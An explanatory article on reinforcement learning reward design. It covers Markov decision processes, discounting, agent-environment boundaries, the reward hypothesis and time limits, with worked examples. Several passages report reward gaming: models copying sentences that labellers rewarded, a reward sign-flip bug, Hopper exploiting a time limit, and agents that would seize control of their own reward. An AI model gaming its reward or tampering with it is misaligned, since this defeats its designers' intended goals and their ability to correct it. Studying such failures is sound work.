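# How the environment of a reinforcement learning system determines its reward and cost

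## What are the environment, the reward and the cost in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error, without showing it the correct action. The system acts and receives a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that actions that led to high numbers become more likely. Programs trained this way have matched or beaten people at Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and developers now also use it to train robots and language models.

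The system's environment produces the reward and the cost, so whoever builds the environment decides which behaviour the training will strengthen, and any mistake they make in building it carries over into the training.

### The loop

Sutton and Barto (2018) define the usual terms in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook. The agent is the part of the system that chooses actions and that learning changes. The environment is everything outside the agent that responds to those actions. At each time step, the agent receives the current state, a description of the situation, and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. The policy is the rule that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It can involve chance, so that in a given state the agent might turn left with probability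 0.7 and right with probability 0.3.

Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, so a robot's motors, joints and sensors belong to the environment even though they are physically part of the robot. They also place the computation of the reward in the environment, but this is open to dispute.

In practice an environment is usually a program. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source library that gives such programs a common form. Each environment has a "reset" function, which puts it in a starting state, and a "step" function, which takes an action, computes the next state, and returns the reward and an observation, which is what the agent can see of that state. A training algorithm written for one of these programs will run on another because the algorithm doesn't depend on how "step" works inside. For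 the same reason, the algorithm learns from whatever reward "step" returns and has no independent check on it.

### Episodes, returns and discounting

Training is often divided into episodes, each a single run from a starting state to an end, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze, after which the environment resets. Towers and colleagues distinguish termination, where the agent reaches a state that ends the task, from truncation, where a time limit cuts the episode off. An algorithm counts all future reward as zero after termination, but after truncation it uses an estimate of the reward that would have followed.

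The agent's objective is to make the expected return as large as possible. In the simplest case the return is the sum of the rewards in the episode. Some tasks have no natural end, though, and there the sum could grow without limit, so the usual definition shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. The return from time t onwards is then

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … = Σ γᵏRₜ₊ₖ₊₁, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

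A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ at 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. He adds that γ can also be interpreted as an assumption that the interaction ends with probability 1 − γ at each step.

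Discounting can determine whether a task is learnable. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a robot receives a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and it shows no improvement. Every escape gives a return of 1, however many steps it takes. A discount factor below 1 or a reward of −1 for each step spent in the maze would give faster escapes a higher return.

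### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a set of rewards and, in Sutton and Barto's formulation, one function that ties them together:

p(s′, r | s, a)

This is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ and returns reward r, given that the agent took action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects the next state and reward.

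The function determines both how the world changes and what reward the agent receives. Many papers split it into transition probabilities and a reward function, which is convenient. But the return depends on both parts, so a designer who changes only the transition probabilities can still change which policy has the highest return.

In an example from Sutton and Barto, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office and runs on a battery whose charge is either high or low. On high charge, the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. On low charge, it can also return to base and recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, the robot collects nothing and gets a reward of −3, and someone has to rescue it and restore the battery to high charge.

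The textbook leaves the remaining quantities as letters. Suppose that a search brings in 2 cans and a wait brings in 1, that a search begun on high charge leaves the charge high half of the time, and that γ is 0.9. Suppose also that a search begun on low charge runs the battery flat with probability 0.4. The function then has two entries for searching on a low battery:

p(low, +2 | low, search) = 0.6

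p(high, −3 | low, search) = 0.4

The average immediate reward of searching is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. Recharging also earns 0 immediately, but it is better because it always leads to a full battery, while searching does so only in the 40% of cases that end in a rescue.

To compare all the actions, one needs the value of each, meaning the expected return from taking it now and acting as well as possible afterwards. An action's value equals its expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. Writing this out for both states, with the best action chosen in each, gives what the field calls the Bellman optimality equations. For this robot there are two equations with two unknowns, and their solution gives these values on a low battery:

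| Chance that a search runs the battery flat | Search | Wait | Recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.7 | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| 40% | 11.7 | 12.2 | 12.4 |

At a 10% risk the robot should keep searching, and at 40% it should go home. With these numbers, the better choice changes at a risk of about 20%. The two rows have the same rewards for cans and rescues and differ only in the battery.

Changing the rewards can also reverse the choice. At the 40% risk, cutting the rescue penalty from 3 to 1 narrowly makes searching the best action again (12.75 against 12.66 for recharging). A rescue also refills the battery, and a penalty of 1 is small enough to make risking one worthwhile.

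A learning agent normally has no access to the function p and has to work from experience. One common method, temporal difference learning, keeps a running estimate V(s) of the value of each state and corrects it after every step. In Murphy's notation the correction is

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where η is a small step size. If the reward plus the discounted estimate for the new state comes out higher than the old estimate, the old estimate goes up a little. The only fresh information in the formula is r and s′, and the environment supplies both.

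### The goal, the function and the signal

The person who bought the robot presumably wants a tidy office, but the reward counts cans. Gaps like this recur throughout reinforcement learning, and three terms help to locate them. The intended goal is what the designers want done. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to what happens in the environment. The reward signal is the sequence of numbers that the learning algorithm receives, which can differ from what the rule was meant to give. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinctions with the terms intended reward, implemented reward function and observed reward.

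*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports an experiment in which the intended goal was for a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. For the reward function, the researchers used a second model, trained to predict which of four continuations human labellers would pick. They also gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in roughly the right place. The labels used to train the second model matched the goal only partly. On a sample of comparisons, a labeller and a researcher chose the same continuation 44% of the time, compared with 62% for two researchers and 25% for random choice.

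Then a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, so the signal became the reverse of the reward function. This would normally produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a term that keeps the model close to ordinary language, so the text stayed fluent. The labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote only such text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished.

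Correcting the sign would fix the reward signal but not any gap between the goal and the reward function. Such a gap was clear in the project's other task, summarising text. After training on 60,000 human judgements, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers still preferred its news summaries to the human-written ones for 84% of articles. Ziegler and colleagues saw a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what the labellers evaluated. Copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check, and the instructions asked labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying.

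Any use of a reward relies on what Sutton called the reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2022) works out the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, without affirming or rejecting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and colleagues, 2024) points out that these conditions exclude goals that treat some outcomes as impossible to compare.

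### Two meanings of cost

Control engineers work on much the same problem, but they minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. They call the agent a controller and the environment a plant. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) compares the two vocabularies. If the reward is the negative of the cost, the policy with the highest expected return also has the lowest expected total cost. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) similarly matches the reward at one step to a negative "stage cost" and the return to a negative accumulated cost.

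The sign is only a convention, but the two fields also tend to define their tasks differently. A control engineer usually starts from a target at which the cost is zero. A standard cost is a weighted sum of the squared distance from the target and the squared size of the control action. With both weights at 1, a heating system that is two degrees off while running at one unit of power has a cost of 4 + 1 = 5, or a reward of −5. The weights set the trade-off between reducing the error and saving power. Reinforcement learning tasks often have no such target. Vernade and colleagues give the example of Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. A reinforcement learning researcher would reward it for running as fast as possible, while a control engineer would more often give it a reference movement to follow and penalise departures from it.

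In reinforcement learning, "cost" can also refer to a second signal that measures harm or expense, such as collisions or energy use. Designers can subtract it from the reward, as in Sutton and Barto's example of a robot arm that earns 1 for each object it puts in place and loses a little for jerky movement. Subtraction sets how much cost a given reward can offset. If each jerky step subtracts 0.1, placing one more object makes up for ten jerky steps. Alternatively, designers can keep the cost separate from the reward and hold it under a limit.

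### What remains after training

The environment matters for safety because developers keep the policy after training and usually leave behind the environment that shaped it. As an exception, Everitt and colleagues model agents that keep learning from rewards while in use, though they note that separate phases of data collection and learning are also common. Where learning has stopped, the system receives no reward that could correct its policy, so it keeps acting in the ways the environment favoured, by design or by accident. For example, a can-collecting robot trained with a battery that fails in one low-charge search out of ten will keep searching at low charge even when put to work with a battery that fails in four out of ten. Measured by the training reward, its expected return from a low battery would be 7.9, compared with 12.4 for a policy of recharging, but the robot no longer receives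 that reward and so doesn't learn to recharge.

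## Why is the reward counted as part of the environment, and who decides what it is?

The can-collecting robot might run the program that computes its reward, 1 for each can, on the same chip as its learning program. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto still treat the reward program as part of the environment, which the agent cannot change at will, because the reward defines the task. An agent that could rewrite that program would be setting its own task.

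The rule is based on what the agent can control, so an agent may know a great deal about its environment, including exactly how its rewards depend on its actions. Sutton and Barto compare this to a Rubik's cube, which a person can understand completely and still fail to solve.

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, reach the same arrangement by a different argument. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so they need a way to give an agent a goal. Building a goal into an agent would limit it to that goal. Explaining the goal in words would work only for agents that understand language, which would exclude even dogs. They instead use a separate channel to send the agent a number, the reward, that indicates how good its situation is. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, and the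 environment determines what produces it. For example, an environment might send a reward of 1.0 with the observation "warm", 0.3 with "hot", and 0 with "cold" or "roasting". An agent that does well in this environment keeps warm without having been told anything about temperature.

Legg and Hutter conclude that fully defining the environment is enough to test an agent in any given way. This goes further than Sutton and Barto's rule because it implies that a designer who has finished the environment has also fully specified the goal.

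### Where the line falls

The line between agent and environment depends on how someone chooses to model the problem. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with an exercise about driving a car. If the actions are movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the engine and brakes belong to the environment. The actions could also be the torques on the tyres. If they are muscle twitches, the driver's arms and legs are part of the environment too. If they are choices of where to drive, the environment includes everything the driver does on the way.

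The textbook doesn't answer the exercise, but its general position is that the line between agent and environment can fall in different places for different purposes, and that the choice of states, actions and rewards determines where. The same reward can be much harder to learn from at one level of control than at another. For example, an agent that controls muscles and receives a reward only on arrival would have to complete a whole journey by trial and error before it learned anything.

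*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) formally defines an agent as a function that takes the history of signals and gives probabilities for the next action, and an environment as a function that takes the same history and gives probabilities for the next observation. Swapping actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. Nothing in these definitions makes one side the learner, so the person who sets up the problem has to choose, and also decides which signals pass between the two. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026), for example, a camera counts as part of the environment even though the designer picked it.

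### What changes when the line moves

Jiang (2019) examines what depends on where we draw the line between agent and environment in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*. Programs that learn Atari games usually shrink the high-resolution screen image before using it. One can treat the shrinking as the environment's last step or as the agent's first. The learning program may run identically in both cases, but the theory describing it can change.

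For example, suppose there are two equally likely situations and only one action, which gives a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The learner cannot tell the situations apart, so it predicts 0.5 for both. If the line between learner and environment is drawn before the situations become indistinguishable, the true values are 1 and 0, and the prediction is wrong both times. If it is drawn afterwards, there is a single situation with a random reward, and the prediction is correct. The average reward is 0.5 in either description, but a standard theoretical lower bound on it is 0.5 in the second description and −0.5 in the first. A bound of −0.5 is useless when no reward is below 0.

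Jiang finds that the following quantities depend on where the line falls:

- the values of states and actions
- the optimal policy and its expected return
- the Bellman error, meaning the amount by which an estimate fails to satisfy the Bellman equation

Anyone can estimate the expected return of a fixed policy by running the policy many times from the usual starting states and averaging the returns.

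The optimal policy can change depending on what the policy can observe. Suppose an episode ends in one of two rooms that look identical to the learner, and a different button gives a reward of 1 in each. A policy that can tell the rooms apart always gets the reward, whichever room it ends up in. The learner would have to guess which button to press, so it does better to steer towards one room and press that room's button. Demonstrations from the better-informed policy can therefore be useless to the learner.

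Some algorithms, such as Fitted Q-Iteration, which repeatedly fits a value estimate to a stored set of experiences, behave the same wherever the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. Monte Carlo tree search depends on the boundary because it returns to the current state many times to try out different futures, and someone has to decide what "the current state" includes. If the search restores a copy of the game's entire memory, it also restores the random number generator, so chance events that depend on the generator become predictable. If it instead replays the observations and actions from the start of the episode, those events stay random. Jiang notes that researchers have trained networks to imitate searches that restored the full memory, although the networks could see only the screen.

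Jiang's analysis is about preprocessing, but similar reasoning applies to the reward. A policy's expected return is the same whether the reward code sits in the environment's file or the agent's, as long as the learning algorithm receives the same numbers. In practice, it matters more whether the agent can change that code and whether the reward suits the agent learning from it.

### When the designer's own goal makes a poor reward

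Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not how it is achieved. A chess program should get a reward only for winning. If it also got one for taking pieces, it might learn to take them even when that loses the game.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that this advice can fail for agents with limited memory or computing power. They distinguish the designer's goals from the agent's reward, and ask which reward leads the agent to best achieve those goals. Singh and Lewis had earlier worked with Barto on the case where evolution is the designer.

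In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a grid of three dead-end corridors. Whenever it eats a worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see a worm only when standing on it. It plans as if its current observation contained everything relevant, so it doesn't keep track of where it has already looked. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

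The alternative reward pays less for eating and adds a bonus for actions that the bird has not taken recently in the same place. The bonus is proportional to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since it last took that action there. A computer search chose the weights, 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the bonus. With these weights, an action left untried for ten steps earns 0.89, about six times as much as a worm. Sorg and colleagues measured the results over 200,000 steps and averaged them over 200 trials:

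| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Limited bird, reward of 1 per worm | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Limited bird, redesigned reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Bird that tracks where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The limited bird did far worse than chance when its reward was the designer's own goal. With the redesigned reward, it did about 65% as well as a bird without the limit.

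However, the benefit depends on the limit. In a companion experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The redesigned reward helped at intermediate depths, in some cases as much as planning at least two more steps ahead. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere in the maze, no other reward could do better than the designer's own. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a reward different from the designer's.

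Their method also addresses part of the worry about chess. They judged each candidate reward by how many worms the bird ate, so a bonus that distracted it from eating would have scored badly. This works only if the designer can measure the real goal during the search, which is easy for worms in a simulation. The boundary rule still holds, because the redesigned reward comes from outside the part that learns.

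### Does the world hand out scores?

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg objects that rewards belong inside the agent, because the world does not contain scores. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, a blog post that credits the argument to Goldberg and Hadi Vafaii, explains it by analogy with colour. Light reaches the eye, and the brain constructs colour from the nerve signals. In the same way, an animal has to infer from changes in the world whether something good has happened. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has an arrow marked "reward" from the environment to the agent, but no animal receives such a signal.

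Sutton and Barto can accept most of this. They presume that animals and robots compute rewards inside their own bodies, but they count those rewards as external to the agent, which is smaller than the body. Legg and Hutter concede even more. They write that a reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the environment's state, and that nothing in a universe itself defines rewards for particular agents. They think the most accurate framework would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a goal system that interprets the environment's state and rewards the agent. They include the goal system in the environment because that is enough for their purposes. They don't give the agent complete control of it, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward forever.

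The best reply to Goldberg is that the reward computation can be inside the animal or robot as long as the part that learns cannot change it at will. In an engineered system, the designer has to ensure this, because a capable agent may be able to access the computation.

Goldberg's objection still helps us avoid treating the reward as a fact about the world. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning environments, uses "environment" for the physical world and its dynamics and "task" for the objective. Having separate words makes it easier to see that the same simulated office could come with a reward for collecting cans, keeping quiet or not scratching the floor.

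### The missing model of the agent

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* argues more broadly that the field has a standard model of the environment, the Markov decision process, but none of the agent. A researcher asked to define an agent might name a learning algorithm such as Q-learning, but that is only one way to build an agent. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan call this imbalance the environment spotlight. They want researchers to study agents as well as environments.

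The bird experiment supports them. Two birds had the same view of the same maze but differed in what they could remember, and the one with the more limited memory needed a redesigned reward to do well. A description of the maze alone would not have revealed this. One proposal for describing the agent as well comes from a talk by Abel, reported by Hadi (2026) in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*. Abel showed a model of an agent with a finite set of internal states, a rule for updating them, and a policy that chooses actions based on them.

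Focusing on the environment has advantages. A framework that assumes nothing about the inside of the agent can test any agent, which is what Legg and Hutter wanted. The focus also suits engineers, who can inspect and edit the environment's code directly but get the policy from training.

### Which goals can a reward express?

Abel and colleagues also question the reward hypothesis, the claim that a reward can express any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* turns this into a precise statement. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles in which chance decides the history. A reward function captures the goal if, from some point in time onwards, it ranks policies in the same order as the preferences do. They then prove that a reward function that looks only at the current step can do this if and only if the preferences meet five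 conditions:

- Completeness: for any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures scales the difference between them by a discount factor and never reverses their order.

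The first four are the classic conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern set out for rational choice under uncertainty.

The fifth condition is specific to decisions over time, and an ordinary goal can violate it. Suppose a patrol robot passes two doors and should check exactly one. If its reward depends only on which door it is at and whether it checks that door, there are four possible rewards, one for checking and one for skipping each door. The two good patrols together contain each of these rewards once, and so do the two bad patrols, in which the robot checks both doors or neither. The two pairs therefore have the same total reward, so the good patrols can't both receive more than both of the bad ones, whatever the four rewards are. Bowling and colleagues trace a case of this form to the fifth condition, because whether it is better to check the second door depends on what happened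 at the first.

The designer can solve this by adding to the state a record of whether the robot has already checked a door. A suitable reward then exists. Whether a reward can express a goal therefore depends partly on what the environment's state includes. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes related work by Ávila Pires and colleagues, who augment the agent's decision problem to allow goals such as keeping a return within a given range.

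Extra memory doesn't help with every goal. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as possible while averaging no more than one collision a month. Each month, plan A makes 40 deliveries with one collision, plan B makes 100 with two, and plan C makes 20 with none. Plan A is better than plan B, which breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides each month whether the robot follows the chosen plan or plan C. Mixing A with C gives an average of 30 deliveries and half a collision. Mixing B with C gives 60 deliveries and one collision, which is within the limit, so this mix is better than the mix of A and C. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use an example of the same form to show that goals with this kind of limit can fall outside the hypothesis.

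Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the theorem but argue that living things routinely break its conditions. An organism has to keep variables such as temperature and acidity within lethal limits, and they compare the drives that do this to constraints like the collision limit. They think completeness also fails, because evolution produces grass and grasshoppers without ranking one above the other.

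One defence of reward is pragmatic. In the discussion that Hadi reports, Michael DeWeese argued that brains do use a common currency, roughly dopamine, for things as different as a walk on the beach and an apple. Apparent violations of the conditions might come from the shortcuts of a limited brain. Bowling and colleagues also separate irrational behaviour from the person's goal, which the person may still be able to state rationally. This defence works better for human inconsistency than for the collision limit, where the designer intends the preference that violates the conditions. The designer can choose a reward that approximates the limit, or use something other than a single reward.

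### Who chooses the reward

These disputes do not settle where rewards come from. According to Hadi, Abel treats that question as separate from whether a reward can express a given set of preferences. Hamidi and Deacon trace animals' rewards to evolution and say that the engineer provides the reward function for artificial systems.

There is little disagreement that people decide what the reward is. Murphy leaves it to the user to define, and Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, observes that it most often comes from a function that a person has explicitly programmed. Bowling and colleagues formally include a designer in their theory, who receives a separate stream of observations, which may include things the agent cannot see, and sends the agent rewards based on it. People also decide how to score agents built on language models. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) defines an environment for these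 agents as a task description, a set of things the agent can do and a way of scoring the result, and a developer has to write all three or run a program that generates them.

Designers can also choose the reward indirectly. In the bird's maze, a computer search set the reward for a worm at 0.147, but Sorg and colleagues had chosen the two quantities the reward could depend on and set up the search to favour whichever reward function led to the most worms.

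## How can the same reward pay for different behaviour in different environments?

A reward function assigns numbers to events, but an agent maximises their total. That total depends on which events the environment makes possible, how likely they are and how long the episode lasts. For the can-collecting robot, a less reliable battery changed which action was best, even though every reward stayed the same. A grid with a pit shows the same effect with simpler arithmetic.

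### The pit and the goal

Suppose an agent moves one square per step and receives a reward of −1 for each step. Reaching the goal ends the episode. Falling into the pit also ends it, with a further penalty of 10. There is no discounting. The goal is 15 steps away and the pit is 2 steps away.

Walking to the goal returns −15, and walking into the pit returns −2 − 10 = −12. Wandering forever loses 1 per step without limit. The best policy is therefore to walk into the pit. The designer presumably meant the −1 to encourage speed and the −10 to mark the pit as a disaster, and each number looks reasonable by itself.

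To get the general condition, let each step cost c, let the goal be G steps away and the pit D steps away, and let the pit's penalty be K. The goal returns −cG and the pit returns −cD − K, so the agent prefers the pit when

K < c(G − D)

The right-hand side is the reward lost by walking the extra distance. Here it is 13, so a penalty of 10 is too small. G and D come from the map, so nobody can tell from the reward function alone whether a penalty of 10 is enough.

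If the pit is 6 steps away instead, the extra walking costs only 9 and the agent goes to the goal. Other changes to the environment can reverse the choice again:

| Environment | Return from goal | Return from pit | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pit 2 steps away | −15 | −12 | Jump in |
| Pit 6 steps away | −15 | −16 | Go to the goal |
| Pit 6 steps away, each move fails 20% of the time | −18.75 | −17.5 | Jump in |
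| Pit 6 squares away, each step covers half a square | −30 | −22 | Jump in |
| Pit 2 steps away, discount factor 0.9 | −7.9 | −10.9 | Go to the goal |
| Pit 2 steps away, episode stops after 10 steps | Out of reach | −12 | Stay out of the pit |

In the third row, a failed move leaves the agent where it was, so each square takes 1.25 steps on average. In the fourth, the designer has only halved the size of the simulation's steps, which doubles the number of penalties on any route. In the last row, every policy that avoids the pit has a return of −10, so walking towards the goal does not improve the agent's return.

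These comparisons assume that the agent learns afresh in each grid, since a policy fixed by earlier training would not change with the map.

### Adding a constant to every reward

If we add 2 to the reward for every step in the original grid, each step earns 1. Reaching the goal then gives a return of 15, and reaching the pit gives 2 − 10 = −8. An agent that reaches neither earns 1 per step for as long as the episode lasts, so the best policy is to avoid ending it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a similar example, in which changing a grid's step reward from −1 to +1 makes every optimal policy avoid the goal.

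A smaller constant penalty per step would have helped. With a penalty of 0.5, the return is −7.5 for reaching the goal and −11 for entering the pit. In this grid, the agent walks to the goal only if the penalty per step is between 0 and about 0.77 (10/13).

Adding a constant c to every reward adds cT to the return of an episode that lasts T steps, so it favours long episodes when c is positive and short ones when c is negative. If every possible path from a given state has the same length, all the returns change by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. Knox points out in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that multiplying all the rewards by a positive number never changes which policy is best.

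Adding a constant c to every reward also doesn't change which policy is best in a continuing task with discounting. Every policy receives the constant at every step forever, so every value rises by c/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, adding 2 to each reward adds 20 to every value. For the can-collecting robot at the 40% risk, the value of searching rises from 11.7 to 31.7, waiting from 12.2 to 32.2, and recharging from 12.4 to 32.4, so recharging is still best.

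The difference comes from what happens after an episode ends. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is 0. Adding a constant to the rewards within the episode doesn't change those zeros, so it changes how good ending the episode is compared with continuing. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves an extreme case of this for an ideal agent that knows its environment exactly. If death implicitly has a value of 0 and all other rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome for the agent. If the rewards lie between −1 and 0, death is the best outcome, and the agent takes any action that is certain to lead to it.

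The same ambiguity affects rewards learned from people's comparisons of behaviour. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that the learned function can fit the comparisons equally well whatever constant is added to it. If a designer uses that function as the reward in a task with episodes of varying length, an arbitrary constant can determine whether the agent tries to finish. The paper's remedy is to add the absorbing state explicitly, with its endless transitions at 0 reward, as a reference point for the other rewards.

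Even where adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change the best policy, it can make that policy harder to learn. The constant shifts values by c/(1 − γ), which becomes very large as γ approaches 1, and the learner has to estimate this shift along with the much smaller differences between actions. *Reward Centering* (2024) proposes subtracting the average reward and finds that this can significantly improve learning in continuing tasks. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested the idea on simulated robots and found average improvements in reward per step of about 9% to 158%, depending on the algorithm.

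### Pole balancing and the maze

Sutton and Barto describe two versions of a control problem in which an agent pushes a cart along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. The pole is reset to vertical after each fall. In the episodic version, a fall ends the episode, and each step without a fall gives a reward of 1. In the continuing version, a fall gives −1, every other step gives 0, and future rewards are discounted. In both versions, the agent does best by keeping the pole up as long as possible.

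The two sets of rewards differ only by a constant of 1. Subtract 1 from the episodic rewards and a step without a fall gives 0, while a fall gives −1. So the continuing version's rewards ought to cause trouble in an episodic task, and without discounting they do. The table compares a policy whose pole falls on every 10th step with one whose pole falls on every 100th:

| Version | Falls on 10th step | Falls on 100th step |
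|---|---|---|
| Episodic, +1 per step without a fall, no discounting | 9 | 99 |
| Episodic, −1 for a fall, no discounting | −1 | −1 |
| Episodic, −1 for a fall, γ = 0.99 | −0.91 | −0.37 |
| Continuing, −1 for a fall, γ = 0.99 | −9.55 | −0.58 |

In the second row, the agent gains nothing by delaying a fall, although it would still do better never to fall. Discounting restores the incentive to delay because a later penalty counts for less. The continuing version adds a further incentive because it also counts every later fall.

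Discounting also gave the maze robot, which received a reward of 1 for getting out, an incentive to leave quickly. But it can make a risky shortcut worth more than a safe route, which the designer may not have intended. Suppose the maze has a safe route of 20 steps and a shortcut of 10 steps with a 5% chance of trapping the robot for good. Without discounting, the safe route is worth 1 and the shortcut 0.95. With γ at 0.99, the safe route is worth 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.83 and the shortcut 0.95 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.87, so the robot should take the shortcut.

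Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the definition of any episodic task, partly because people don't discount when they judge outcomes. Without discounting, the maze's other reward, −1 per step, gives a return equal to the negative of the time taken. The learning algorithm may still use a discount factor to keep learning stable, but Knox treats that factor as separate from the one that defines the task.

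Knox also shows how far ahead a discounted agent looks. In autonomous driving, a time step often lasts a tenth of a second. With γ at 0.99, a reward 22.9 seconds away counts for a tenth of its full value, and one about a minute away has almost no effect. If an engineer shortened the simulator's steps to a hundredth of a second and left γ alone, a reward only 2.3 seconds away would count for a tenth of its full value.

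Two rewards can also have the same best policy but differ in how quickly an agent finds it. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compares a reward of 1 at the goal with a penalty of 1 per step in a corridor where the agent can move only left or right. If the agent starts with all its value estimates at zero, the goal reward gives it no guidance until it reaches the goal by chance. With the step penalty, its estimates for the actions it tries fall below those for untried actions, so it explores more systematically. With a discount factor of 0.95, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions is also larger under the step penalty (0.0485) than under the goal reward (0.0024).

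### Time limits

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that how to treat a time limit depends on its purpose. If the task itself lasts a fixed time, the limit is part of the environment, and the agent needs to know how much time remains. If the limit exists only to give the agent a variety of starting points, the agent should learn as though the episode had continued.

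One of their examples has two states. In state A, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit and gives −1 at every step. If the episode has a fixed length, the best policy is to wait in A until the last step and then jump. An agent that can't tell how much time remains has to treat every moment in A alike, and its best policy is to stay there. If the task never ends, staying is the best policy for any agent that gives enough weight to future rewards.

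Pardo and colleagues also built a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, standing still is free, and an episode lasts at most three steps. They trained three agents on it:

- An agent that knew the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could get there and otherwise stood still.
- An agent that treated the time limit as a mere interruption always headed for the goal worth 50.
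- A standard agent, which did neither, always headed for the nearest goal even when it couldn't arrive in time.

The first two policies are both correct, for different tasks. The third comes from a flaw in the learning. The standard agent counts future reward as zero when time runs out, but at other times it uses its estimate for the next state. Since it can't tell the two situations apart, it averages the two values, and so assigns some of the goals' value to squares from which it can't reach them.

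When the time limit isn't part of the task, the learner should treat a timeout as truncation and still count its estimate of future reward.

One example is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When episodes were limited to 300 steps and the robot received the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This is the best policy for 300 steps, but the robot would fall over if the simulation continued. With the correction for timeouts, a Hopper trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

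Knowing the time can also change how much risk is worth taking. In another environment that Pardo and colleagues built, a car in a slow queue earns 1 for reaching an exit nine places ahead before time runs out. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time, while overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a collision 10% of the time. A collision ends the episode but carries no other penalty. An agent that knew the remaining time adjusted its overtaking to the time and distance left. With the same reward function and the same place in the queue, the car should therefore drive more dangerously when it is short of time.

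### Unrewarded final states

The zero after a true ending can have a large effect when all the other rewards have the same sign. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), a simulated pendulum has to balance upright, and the episode ends early if it leans too far. If the agent receives only negative rewards, ending the episode stops them, so the search for a good policy can settle on making the pendulum lean too far. The usual remedies are a penalty for ending early or an "alive bonus" for every step before the end. Designers still end episodes early because this typically makes training much faster.

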